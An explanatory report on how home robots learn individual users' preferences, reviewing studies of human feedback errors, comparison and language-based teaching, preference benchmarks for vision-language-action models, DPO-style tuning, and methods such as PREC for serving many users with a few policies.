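Errors confined to similar-looking pairs often did less harm than evenly spread errors, because a wrong answer about two similar clips teaches the robot little that is false. In another test, a small vision-language model taught a program to balance a pole. The model was wrong 46 percent of the time, mostly about similar images, but the program still learned far more than it did when the same share of errors was spread evenly. A similar pattern may explain how the five students taught a backflip. But Li and colleagues did not test human teachers, so it is unclear which pattern ordinary users' errors follow.

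### How people change while they teach

People may also change their standards during a lesson. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed data from 50 people who had watched a program learn three simulated games: bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Each person gave the program a running score between −1 and 1 for five or ten minutes per game. Many gave very different scores to similar behaviour. Ji and Chen attribute this to people rewarding a beginner for trying but later expecting results.

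Inattention could produce the same pattern. Better evidence for drift is that programs did better when trained on comparisons between scores given close together than on comparisons from the whole session. Ji and Chen turned every ten consecutive scores, about five seconds' worth, into 45 comparisons, and treated small differences as ties.

The teachers also differed in skill. An earlier study of the same 50 people found that those who did best on cognitive tests trained better programs. Ji and Chen's method beat its predecessor, GUIDE, on all three games with the top 15 as teachers, but did slightly worse than GUIDE on the treasure hunt with all 50.

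A person who adjusts a reward function by hand can also fit it too closely to one learning program or setting. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth and colleagues, 2023) studied experts who write a reward function, see how a program learns from it and then revise it. Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such reward functions often overfit in this way, and can then lead to much worse performance on the actual task. Paul could make the same mistake with sliders. If his robot tends to cut corners, he might set the weight for clearance too high to compensate. After a software update that fixes the corner-cutting, the robot would make needlessly wide detours.

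People can teach better if they know what the robot has already learned, but its questions may mislead them. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. If it chooses questions only by how much it expects to learn from the answers, it may show two carrying heights and stack the dishes in the wrong place both times. The user will think it hasn't learned where to stack them. The paper's method also favours questions that reveal what the robot has learned, so both options would stack the dishes correctly and differ only in height. The robot may learn slightly less from such a question. CMA-ES-IG makes a similar trade-off when it shows users options that get visibly better.

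### How long people will keep going

People with paralysis have more to gain from a home robot than most people, but long lessons tire them more. For *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) recruited ten adults, with an average age of 45, whose partial or complete paralysis limited the use of their arms. The participants watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and placing them near a user, then said how fast it should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how much distance it should keep.

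Each participant used three methods:

- In a questionnaire, they chose a level for each setting in seven situations. This took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average.
- In plain words, they said or typed whatever they thought of the robot's behaviour. This took 6 minutes 16 seconds, and the responses ranged from 4 to 226 words.
- In comparisons, they chose between pairs of settings. Covering every pair would have taken 153 comparisons, but the researchers stopped the session after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. By then participants had completed about 41. At that pace, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

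Participants rated plain words as less burdensome than comparisons on every measure of workload. They rated plain words as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, but slightly worse for effort and frustration. The researchers attributed the worse scores to one participant who had just done the comparisons and was exhausted.

A language model turned the participants' remarks into rules. For example, if someone disliked having the robot close to their side, the robot might keep a medium distance by default and a large one when approaching from the side. The model first used a framework from occupational therapy to identify the need behind each remark, such as weakness on one side or a wish to feel safe. It then wrote the rules as yes-or-no decision trees, which a person can check. Participants mostly agreed with the resulting settings, which three occupational therapists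 judged safe.

The comparison method was a weak baseline because it asked about every pair. A program that picks its questions by information gain might need far fewer questions. Shankar and colleagues argue that even such programs ask too much of this group, but they didn't test one. The questionnaire was also the fastest method, so it may be enough for three settings. The researchers object that somebody has to write a new questionnaire for each new thing the robot can do.

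The researchers did not run the rules on a robot or compare the behaviour the three methods would produce. Everyone in the study could speak or type, and the researchers warn that the method may work less well for people who rely on other ways to communicate.

The table below combines these results with measurements from other studies. The tasks and participants differed, so the times are only roughly comparable. A dash means none of these studies measured the quantity.

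| Method | Skill or practice | Time | Information | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two clips | No robotics knowledge (Cheng and colleagues) | About 44 seconds each (Shankar and colleagues) | At most 1 bit | Nearly 40% wrong on backflips (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Ranking three clips | – | 27 seconds to watch three handovers (Dennler and colleagues) | At most 2.6 bits | – |
| Questionnaire | – | 4 minutes for three settings in seven situations (Shankar and colleagues) | – | – |
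| Plain words | Speaking or typing | 6 minutes for the same three settings (Shankar and colleagues) | – | A program misread almost a quarter of vague instructions (Hwang and colleagues) |
| Running scores | – | 5 to 10 minutes per game (Ji and Chen) | Ten scores give 45 overlapping comparisons | Different scores for similar behaviour (Ji and Chen) |
| Thumbstick | – | 11 minutes for four settings (Schäfer and colleagues) | – | – |
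| Correcting the arm by hand | A tutorial with two practice runs (Wang and colleagues) | Up to an hour for 64 runs | – | Too few corrections for a bad robot, needless ones for a good robot |
| Demonstrating by remote control | Use of a headset or controllers | – | 120 demonstrations for a mediocre result (Korkmaz and Bıyık) | – |
| Doing the chore on camera | – | About a fifth of the time by remote control (Bıyık) | One demonstration, given a library of similar recordings | – |

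Many of the gaps are in the last column because researchers can count a teacher's errors only if they know what the teacher wanted. Usually they know this only because they assigned the preference, as in the FLEX study, so these results don't show how often people misstate their own preferences.

The times also come from people who had agreed to take part in a study, usually with a researcher present. None of the studies in the table followed people at home for weeks, so they can't show whether Paul would still be correcting his robot in the second month. People who finish a 30-minute session in a laboratory might give up after five minutes at home.

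### Borrowing other people's answers

An owner could do less if strangers did some of the teaching. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, tested this with a method called HuGE, for human guided exploration:

1. The robot tries things and stores images of the situations it reaches.
2. Strangers see two of these images on a website and pick the one closer to the goal. In an example from MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, the goal is to open a kitchen cabinet. One image shows an open cabinet and the other an open microwave.
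3. From these answers, the program learns to estimate how far each situation is from the goal, using the Bradley-Terry model.
4. The robot usually returns to a situation that seems close to the goal and explores from there.
5. A separate program learns the policy from the robot's own records. It treats whatever situation an attempt reached as if that had been the goal, so even a failed attempt is a correct example of how to get somewhere.

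The strangers' answers affect only where the robot explores. Wrong answers therefore slow its learning but don't teach it to do the wrong thing, which they could if the program used them as a reward.

The researchers collected 2,678 answers from 109 people in 13 countries, aged 18 to over 65, to teach a robot in a simulated kitchen. Giving 30 answers took less than two minutes on average, so the participants spent about three hours in total. The robot learned faster from their answers than from simulated ones. Separate tests used a real robot. After five demonstrations of each task, it learned to pick and place objects with about 130 answers and 20 hours of practice, and to draw with 150 answers and 6 hours of practice.

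MIT News suggests that a method like this could one day spare owners from demonstrating each task at home. Paul would have much less demonstrating to do, but the robot would have to practise in his kitchen and send pictures of it to strangers.

But in HuGE, people judge which situation is closer to the goal, and they mostly agree. Like ReWiND, HuGE doesn't account for how the robot gets there, so carrying a cup over Paul's laptop still counts as a success.

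Strangers could also answer questions about manner, but then they would disagree for good reasons. In Pref-GUIDE, Ji and Chen combined people's answers by training a separate reward function for each of the 50 people and averaging the functions' votes on every pair of clips. They then trained a final reward function on those averages. This worked about as well with all 50 teachers as with the best 15. On the two harder games, it beat a reward function designed by experts.

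In those games, everyone wanted the program to find the treasure or win at hide-and-seek, so averaging mostly removed errors. When people want different things, averaging also overrides the minority's preference. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer the direct route and 40 prefer the detour. The average vote is 0.6, and a reward function that fits it scores the direct route ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher than the detour. A robot that picks the highest-scoring route will take the direct one every time, so the 40 people who prefer the detour never get it.

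The average also doesn't show how divided people are. If 20 people preferred the direct route and the other 80 had no preference, the average would again be 0.6, because a tie counts as half a vote. The direct route would then be a good choice for everyone, whereas in the first case it would be a bad choice for Paul. The program can't tell the two cases apart unless it keeps the individual votes and groups people by taste.

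## Do general-purpose robot models follow preferences in new settings?

Robots would have less need to learn each user's taste if users could say what they want. A VLA takes a written instruction as input, so Paul could add "keep the cup away from the laptop" to "bring me my coffee" instead of giving comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. This works only if the wording of an instruction changes how the robot moves as well as which task it does.

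### Putting the manner into the instruction

Most VLAs learn from recordings labelled with a short task, such as "fold the T-shirt". One person may have folded quickly and another carefully, but both recordings have the same label, so the model has no words to link to the difference. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, warn that training naively on such a mixture makes a model average the different strategies together. Their VLA, built at Physical Intelligence, also receives a description of how each recorded run went:

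- its speed, as the number of steps rounded to the nearest 500
- its quality, as a score from 1 to 5 given by a human annotator
- whether the robot made a mistake in each stretch
- the current subtask, such as "open the fridge door"
- images of what the scene should look like a moment later

Training randomly leaves out parts of this description, so the model can work with whichever parts it gets. During use, the operator can ask for high speed, high quality and no mistakes. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization flaws included*, the company reports that this one model matches the specialised π*0.6 models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes.

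With labels like these, Paul could ask the robot to carry things more slowly, but no label covers distance from a laptop, and the quality score reflects an annotator's opinion. Ai and colleagues add images partly because some things, such as the look of a neatly folded T-shirt, are hard to put into words. But a second model normally generates those images from the written instruction, so they would show Paul's way of folding only if he had managed to describe it.

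A VLA can also learn to ignore its instructions. If every training recording that shows a mug and a coaster ends with the mug on the coaster, the model can predict the action from the camera image alone. *LangForce* (2026) calls this a vision shortcut, where a policy that should depend on both the image and the instruction comes to depend only on the image. Such a robot would act the same if a user added "keep away from the laptop" to the instruction.

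### Testing six models on stated preferences

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores task success and preference satisfaction separately. It extends LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects like mugs, bowls and groceries. Each of the benchmark's 312 tasks has an instruction, a layout and either a preference or, for comparison, no preference. The benchmark includes 37 preferences of three kinds.

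| Kind | Number | What it affects | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 8 | The path and speed of the arm | Slow down; keep away from the stove |
| Skill | 14 | How the robot performs a step | Pick up by the handle; push instead of lifting |
| User profile | 15 | Which object or place the robot chooses | Prefers red objects; keeps food in the upper drawer |

Profile preferences almost change the task itself. For example, if a user prefers red cups, a robot that brings a blue one has arguably done the wrong task.

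Software scores motion preferences from the recorded trajectory. For skill preferences, it checks key points of the movement and has a vision-language model inspect images of the run. For profiles, it checks which objects the robot handled. Each run then gets a mark of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, and the satisfaction score is

satisfaction = (1/N) × sum over all N runs of (success × mark)

where success is 1 or 0. A failed run counts as zero and stays in the average, so satisfaction can never be higher than the success rate. Dividing satisfaction by the success rate gives the average mark per successful run, which is closer to preference satisfaction as defined at the start.

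The researchers gave six VLAs the task and the preference together, without any training on preferences. The figures are percentages.

| Model | No preference: success | Motion: success | Motion: satisfaction | Skill: success | Skill: satisfaction | Profile: success and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 24.4 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2 | 70.0 | 7.3 | 64.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
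| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 20.7 | 76.9 | 11.5 | 9.8 |
| π0-fast | 86.9 | 80.0 | 27.6 | 73.1 | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| UniVLA | 80.8 | 90.0 | 10.2 | 71.8 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 60.0 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, completed 97.5 percent of the motion-preference tasks but scored only 24.4 percent on satisfaction. That is the score it would get if every success earned the 1/4 mark, since 0.975 × 0.25 = 0.244. The skill preferences show the same pattern, with 100 percent success and 25 percent satisfaction. Other mixtures of marks could give these averages, such as full marks for a quarter of the successes and zero for the rest. But two results of exactly a quarter suggest that the robot did each task in its usual way, and that the usual way tends to earn 1/4. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that π0.5 completes these tasks while ignoring the preference.

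With user profiles, π0.5's success rate fell to 19.1 percent. Success and satisfaction were identical for all six models here, so choosing the wrong object apparently counted as failing the task.

The paper also reports an overall satisfaction score of 37.9 percent for π0.5. This can't be an average of the model's scores for the three kinds of preference, because it is higher than all of them. The same is true of three other models, so the separate scores are safer to rely on.

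The six models did not include π0.7. Its speed labels might help with "speed up" and "slow down", but they would not obviously help with "keep away from the stove".

### What fine-tuning adds

The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations that satisfied the preferences. A person demonstrated each new skill once, and planning software generated many variations from it, producing an average of more than 100 demonstrations per task. The table compares the results of three ways of training, again in percent. "Hinted" means the prompt implied the preference without stating it.

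| Training | No preference: success | All preferences: success | All preferences: satisfaction | Motion: satisfaction | Skill: satisfaction | Profile: satisfaction | Hinted: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | – | 85.0 | 82.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 85.2 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary tasks, then preferences | 52.3 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 67.4 | 72.1 | 81.0 | 68.3 |
| Both mixed together | 91.0 | 84.6 | 84.5 | 66.1 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 70.1 |
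| Preferences only, unseen layouts | – | 37.5 | 28.4 | 43.4 | 26.9 | 20.6 | – |

In familiar layouts, satisfaction reached about 82 percent, and successful runs scored 0.97 on average. The model could therefore learn these preferences when given examples.

When the model learned ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards, it completed only 52.3 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 91.0 percent when the researchers mixed the two. Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on something new, and a robot that leaves the factory with general skills and then learns from its owner is trained in the same order. A manufacturer could mix each household's lessons with its own original training data. However, satisfaction with motion preferences, the kind Paul has about his laptop, was lower with mixed training (66.1 percent) than with training on preferences alone (85.4 percent).

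Mixed training also helped the model follow preferences given as hints, raising its score from 42.6 to 70.1 percent. A hint might be "The mug just came out of the microwave", followed by a remark that it is too hot to touch, instead of "pick up by the handle". The improvement is useful because people often talk this way. But the model had already trained on the preferences behind the hints, so the test doesn't show that it could work out a new one.

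Fine-tuning is becoming easier to get. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let customers in a beta programme upload their own data and fine-tune its latest models. This suits a company with robots and engineers, but Paul would still need someone to produce the demonstrations.

### Moving the furniture

Satisfaction fell from 82.5 to 28.4 percent when the model faced layouts it had not seen, with the same tasks and preferences. Most of the loss came from the robot failing at the task, as its success rate dropped from 85.0 to 37.5 percent. The average score for successful attempts also fell, from 0.97 to 0.76.

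In new layouts, the fine-tuned model scored barely higher than π0.5 without preference training (26.9 against 25.0 for skill preferences, and 20.6 against 19.1 for profile preferences). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fine-tuned model, because the earlier test used lightly edited versions of standard LIBERO layouts. Still, if Paul rearranged his living room, a robot trained this way might lose both much of its ability to carry the cup and what it had learned about carrying it his way.

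More variety in the training data helps. With a fixed budget of 2,250 demonstrations, Li and colleagues got better results by spreading them over five layouts than over two. Adding examples from the same layouts with no preference also helped. They suggest that these examples separate the effect of the preference from that of the task and layout. If one kitchen always appears with "slow down", the model can learn the same vision shortcut, moving slowly whenever it sees that kitchen.

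This is awkward for learning at home, because a household can give many demonstrations but has only a few rooms to give them in. Even with more data, performance stayed low when both the task and the layout were new.

*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. The researchers trained a policy to follow and recognise preferences on one set of labelled tasks, then tested it on two new tasks before adapting it to them. It followed the preference in 80 percent of cases on one task and 88 percent on the other, but completed the tasks less often. Two tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is consistent with the benchmark, where a new layout reduced the success rate more than it reduced how well successful runs followed the preference.

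### Two instructions at once

A user may want a robot to hold a cup by the handle and also keep it low. Li and colleagues trained a model on each preference in a pair separately, then asked it to follow both at once. It completed the task and satisfied both preferences in 25.0 percent of runs, compared with a score of 58.3 percent under the conditions it had trained on.

The reverse was harder still. After training on two preferences together and on one of them alone, the model had to follow the other alone. It completed 37.5 percent of the tasks but scored zero on satisfaction. It had apparently learned the two preferences as a single behavior and could not separate them.

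Other tests gave the model conflicting instructions. When two preferences conflicted, the researchers scored the robot on whichever one it satisfied better. Even so, satisfaction fell from 63.4 to 47.8 percent, and the robot did not consistently favor either preference. When a preference conflicted with the task, the robot followed the task in 33.3 percent of runs, the preference in 29.2 percent, and neither in 37.5 percent.

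Asking is the sensible response to many such conflicts, but the benchmark gives no credit for noticing a conflict or asking about it. It also treats the instructions as coming from one user, although at home they may come from two people who disagree.

### What the benchmark leaves out

All of these tests took place in simulation and covered only preferences that a short phrase can express and a program can measure. Those are the easiest preferences for a user to state, so the results are little evidence of how well a robot would follow Paul's wish to protect his grandmother's bowl, or any preference he would have to show because he can't describe it.

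Fifteen people rated how plausible the preferences were for a household and how closely the demonstrations resembled human behaviour, giving averages of 8.35 and 9.11 out of 10. But no user taught the robot their own preference or judged whether it had met one, so a mark of 1 means the run passed the researchers' test. The variation the paper reports for the fine-tuned models comes from testing the same trained models ten times. Retraining them might give different results.

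### Learning from pairs of runs

Fine-tuning on demonstrations shows a model only what to do. It can also learn from the contrast between a run the user likes and one they don't. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method from work on language models, does this without a separate reward function. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, but replaces the reward with a measure of how much more likely the policy has become to produce a trajectory:

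P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]))

π(A) is the probability that the current policy produces trajectory A, π₀(A) is the probability under the original policy, and β sets how much weight a change between the two carries. Training adjusts the policy so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made.

Suppose a robot picks up a bag of chips by its edge 20 percent of the time and squeezes the middle the other 80 percent. Paul prefers the edge. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the formula gives his choice a probability of 50 percent. If training changes the shares to 60 and 40 percent, the ratios become 3 and 0.5. With β = 1, the probability of his choice rises to 3 / (3 + 0.5) = 86 percent.

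The drawback is that this takes many choices. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) report that collecting 200 rankings for a single task took them about a day.

### RAPL: teaching the robot what to look at

Part of the problem is that a camera image contains far more than the user cares about. A program that learns a reward directly from images may latch on to the background or the robot's own arm. Tian and colleagues' method, RAPL (representation-aligned preference-based learning), spends the user's answers on correcting this first:

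1. The user ranks short videos of the robot in sets of three.
2. A neural network turns each video into a series of points, one per frame. If the user ranked the videos A, B, C from best to worst, training moves the points so that B is closer to A than C is.
3. The program scores a new video by comparing it with one the user liked. It pairs up their frames so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport. A smaller mismatch means a higher reward.
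4. The program uses these rewards to rank many more videos itself, and DPO tunes the policy on its rankings.

In step 2, the probability that B is more similar to A than C is follows the Bradley-Terry model with distances in place of rewards:

P = exp(−d(A, B)) / [exp(−d(A, B)) + exp(−d(A, C))]

Suppose the robot holds the chips by the edge in A and B but squeezes them in C, and A and C have the same lighting. An untrained network might put A at a distance of 3 from B and 1 from C, which gives P = 12 percent. If training swaps those distances, P rises to 88 percent, and lighting affects the distances less than grip does.

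On a real robot arm, the researchers used 20 rankings per task to generate 200 more. The policies were smaller than a VLA, and each had been trained on 100 demonstrations of its task. The table shows the share of 15 trials in which the robot behaved as the user wanted.

| Task and preference | Before tuning | RAPL, 20 rankings | Ordinary reward learning, 20 rankings | Ordinary reward learning, 60 rankings | 100 rankings labelled by hand |
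|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hold the fork by its handle and place it gently | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Hold the chips by the edge of the bag | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

RAPL did about as well on average with 20 rankings as DPO did with 100 hand-labelled ones. Tian and colleagues base their figure of five times less human preference data on this comparison. A difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials, and RAPL did worse on the fork. The researchers also didn't try DPO with fewer than 100 hand-labelled rankings, so "five times" compares two amounts they chose and may not reflect how many rankings each method needs.

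In simulation, researchers used RAPL to learn a reward from videos of one make of robot arm, then used that reward to train another make. The second arm did about as well as it did when trained with the true reward. This is useful for a household that replaces its robot, although the experiment didn't test the robot in a new room.

A program with a known reward function produced the rankings in the simulations. In the real tests, someone the paper calls "the end-user" provided the rankings and also graded the results. The paper doesn't describe a group of participants. As in the FLEX study, almost everyone would share these preferences.

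### GRAPE: preferences without a person

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, applied a version of DPO to a VLA called OpenVLA. Their method compares whole trajectories instead of single steps, and the robot needs no human rankings:

1. The robot attempts each task several times.
2. A vision-language model divides the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it and putting it on a plate.
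3. GPT-4o writes a cost function for each stage, based on an objective such as avoiding collisions.
4. The program scores each attempt by combining these costs with whether the task succeeded and how likely the VLA was to produce that attempt.
5. Training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers trained three versions with different objectives. On a real robot arm, they compared these with OpenVLA fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

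| Version | Collision rate | Average steps | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 53.3% | 142 | 34.6% |
| Tuned for safety | 29.8% | 146 | 54.3% |
| Tuned for efficiency | 58.5% | 126 | 51.7% |
| Tuned for task completion | 38.6% | 132 | 58.5% |

The versions differ much as Ines and Paul do. Tuning for efficiency made the robot faster but slightly more prone to collisions. Tuning for safety nearly halved collisions, though the robot took a few more steps. All three versions completed more tasks than the original, so tuning how a robot does a task need not make it less able to complete it.

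But the researchers chose the objectives and thresholds, and a language model wrote the cost functions, so the rankings did not draw on any user's preferences. Paul could supply his own objective, but the result would depend on how GPT-4o translated it into code. The score also favours attempts the VLA was already likely to make, which could count against an unusual preference.

### Drive My Way: thirty real drivers

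*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from people's own behaviour. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving habits, then drove through 20 traffic scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals.

One neural network turns a driver's questionnaire answers into a list of numbers, and another does the same for stretches of their driving. Training makes the two lists more similar if they come from the same driver and less similar if they don't. The driving policy, a vision-language-action model (VLA), receives the list from the questionnaire as an input, and reinforcement learning rewards it for acting as that driver did. For a new customer, the system can then compute the list from the questionnaire alone.

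The researchers trained the policy on 25 drivers and kept five for testing. They grouped all the drivers by their past driving and checked how often the policy's driving fell into the same group as the driver it was meant to match. It did so on 92 percent of test routes for two drivers from the training set and 83 percent for two new drivers. A rival method that set weights for speed and comfort scored 25 and 33 percent. Preferences transferred better to new people here than LIBERO-PeRM found they did to new layouts, but matching a group is easier than matching an individual.

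Passengers can also give instructions such as "I'm late for work". The reward is a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort, and the instruction changes the weights and some limits, such as how close the car may get to a collision. Instructions affected travel time much more when the weights were adjustable. With fixed weights, trips averaged 19.7 seconds under aggressive instructions and 22.5 seconds under conservative ones. With adjustable weights, they averaged 26.9 and 47.4 seconds. The car successfully completed 67.4 percent of routes under aggressive instructions and 71.6 percent under conservative ones.

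The long-term habits in this study came from the 30 drivers, but GPT-5 proposed the weights that defined each instruction, within limits set for aggressive, neutral and conservative driving, and experts reviewed them. Ten evaluators rated how closely the policy's driving resembled each driver's own, and gave the two new drivers' versions 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10. A close resemblance may not be what the driver wants, since someone who brakes late when driving may prefer a gentler ride as a passenger. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested the system in a real car.

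## How can one manufacturer serve many users who want different things?

A manufacturer could ship the same behaviour to everyone, train a separate policy for every customer, or train one policy and give it a description of each user, as Drive My Way did for drivers. The choice affects how well the robot suits each user, how much each user has to teach it and how much testing the manufacturer has to do.

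### One policy, thousands or a few

If every robot runs the same policy, each user's answers improve it for everyone, so nobody has to give many answers, and the manufacturer has only one policy to test. If users agree with each other, this is also the most efficient way to learn. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) argue from a mathematical bound in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that, in that case, a model that can tell users apart will generally need more training data to do equally well.

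The best argument against using one policy for all users is that it can't satisfy everyone when they disagree. If 51 percent of users prefer one option and 49 percent prefer the other, following the majority always disappoints the 49 percent. Choosing at random in those proportions disappoints every user about half the time. A separate policy for each user could please them all.

A separate policy for each customer can learn only from that customer's answers, and someone has to check every policy. Suppose a manufacturer wants to be 95 percent sure that a policy spills coffee on fewer than one trip in a thousand. It needs about 3,000 trips in a row without a spill, because a policy that spills on exactly one trip in a thousand would get that far only 5 percent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). At two minutes per trip, testing takes 100 hours for one policy and a million hours for 10,000. Simulation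 can replace some of these trips, but probably not all of them for a robot that carries hot drinks around people.

As a compromise, the manufacturer could offer a few policies, each for a group of users with similar tastes. Three policies would take 300 hours to test, and each could learn from thousands of users. But a user whose tastes fall between two groups would get a policy that doesn't quite fit.

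### Who gains and who loses

Suppose ten people use the robot. Seven want speed and three want care. Each person's satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and there are three common ways to sum it up:

- The mean measures total satisfaction, however unevenly people share it.
- The average of the worst-off 30 percent shows how the least satisfied users fare.
- The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so one very low score pulls it down sharply.

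| Design | Seven hurried users | Three careful users | Mean | Worst-off 30% | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fast policy | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| One compromise policy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two policies | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Two policies are better than either single policy on every measure, even though the hurried users lose 0.05 each, perhaps because their policy now has fewer answers to learn from. If the manufacturer can use only one policy, the fast policy is better on the mean and the compromise is better on the other two measures.

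All of this assumes that one person's 0.6 is worth as much as another's, which comparisons can't show. The geometric mean avoids part of the problem, because doubling all of Ines's scores would raise every design's geometric mean by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. But someone still has to decide what counts as zero satisfaction.

### How much do people disagree?

Separate policies are worthwhile only if people's preferences differ and are fairly stable. In *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people what a companion robot should do in 210 home situations described in writing. In one, the robot's battery is low and it has a job to do in about 25 minutes. Seventeen people saw this situation, and 16 gave a valid first choice. Of those 16, 11 most wanted the robot to go and charge. Only one most wanted it to keep the user company quietly, although 12 of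 the 17 called that appropriate.

On average, the most popular first choice in a situation got 51.5 percent of the votes, but people also accepted many options that weren't their favourite. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, answer as 16 different personalities, and took its most common answer for each situation. That answer matched a person's first choice only 41.0 percent of the time, but people marked it as appropriate 81.5 percent of the time and as inappropriate 11.7 percent. A single policy might therefore be acceptable to most people most of the time without being their favourite.

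Some of the disagreement may also come from people answering inconsistently. The questionnaire repeated one question for each person, and only 43 of 99 people gave the same first choice both times. The most popular answer to each question matched 49.1 percent of all first choices, so a person's earlier answer predicted their choice no better than the most popular answer did. This comparison somewhat favors the popular answers, because the researchers identified them from the same responses they used to test them. One repeated question per person is also weak evidence.

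Individual tastes become visible when each person gives more answers. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from film recommender systems. The program learns a short list of numbers for each person and another for each scene, then combines them to predict how appropriate that person would find a robot's action in that scene. People who rate scenes alike get similar numbers, so the program can predict ratings a person never gave.

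The researchers tested it on ratings from 444 people, who each judged about 21 simulated living-room scenes for jobs such as vacuuming and carrying drinks. Predictions from the best model that used only the scene had a correlation of 0.31 with people's ratings. Adding the individual part raised this to 0.57. For ratings of how a robot moved around people, the correlation rose only from 0.92 to 0.94, which suggests that a shared policy is nearly enough there, but only 12 people gave those ratings.

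The 0.57 may also overstate how much people's wishes differ, because the program includes an offset for each person that reflects how generously they score. Someone who rates everything a point higher than Paul doesn't necessarily want the robot to do anything differently.

### PREC: sorting users into groups

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, published in July 2026, presents a method called PREC (preference-based reward clustering) that learns a few policies for many users. Its authors have in mind fairly simple machines such as exoskeletons, for which medical regulators may require each policy to be validated. The manufacturer chooses the number of groups, and each user labels a different set of short clips as good or bad. PREC then works as follows:

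1. A neural network, the *shared encoder*, learns to predict how the robot's state will change from one moment to the next. It trains on everyone's clips without the labels, so wrong labels can't affect it. PREC then freezes it.
2. Each group gets a small network of its own that turns the encoder's output into a reward. A clip's score is its average reward, and the probability that a member of the group calls it good is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)).
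3. PREC assigns each user to the group whose reward best explains their labels.
4. It retrains each group's reward on its members' labels, along with a small contribution from everyone else's. This is the "leaky" update.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 eight times.
6. It trains one policy per group with reinforcement learning on stored data, so no robot has to experiment in anyone's home.

For step 3, suppose Paul has labelled three clips. The careful group's reward gives his labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.50. The hurried group's reward gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.06. If the groups were equally likely beforehand, PREC assigns him to the careful group.

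The leaky update keeps a small group from relying too heavily on a few people's labels by also counting labels from outside the group, each at 0.05 times the weight of one from inside. If 30 users give 50 labels each and only three of them are in the careful group, those three contribute 150 labels and the other 27 contribute the equivalent of 67.5, or 31 percent of the careful group's total. In the large group, labels from the three careful users make up less than 1 percent of the total.

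The leak therefore pulls minorities towards the majority much more than the reverse. This makes sense when the minority has 150 labels. But a manufacturer with 10,000 customers might have 1,000 in the careful group, with 50,000 labels among them. That group would hardly need outsiders' labels, yet a leak of 0.05 would still give those labels 31 percent of the weight. A smaller leak would probably work better.

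### What the PREC tests found

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated bodies that walk, run or hop. A program simulated 30 users, each giving different weights to three features, such as posture, energy use and regularity of gait. Each user labelled 50 or 100 clips. Some tests also altered 16 or 28 percent of the labels by adding the errors described earlier, such as random slips and short memory.

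PREC sorted the users well. On a scale where 1 means everyone is much closer to their own group than to any other, it scored 0.64 with two groups and 0.54 with five, while the best rival method scored 0.62 and 0.27. The rivals estimated each user's taste separately before forming groups, which is unreliable with so few labels.

When the labels contained no errors, PREC with three or five groups produced higher satisfaction than every rival method on all four robot bodies, whether the researchers measured satisfaction by the mean, the worst-off 30 percent or the geometric mean. The rivals included a single policy for everyone and a separate policy for each user. PREC's advantage largely persisted at both levels of labelling error.

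PREC's two unusual parts, the leak and the shared encoder, both seem to help. On one of the walking bodies, the worst-off users scored 0.48 with the full method, 0.36 without the leak, and 0.19 without either. At least one number in this comparison must be wrong, though. For one variant, the paper reports a geometric mean of 0.421 and an ordinary mean of 0.413, but a geometric mean can't exceed the ordinary mean.

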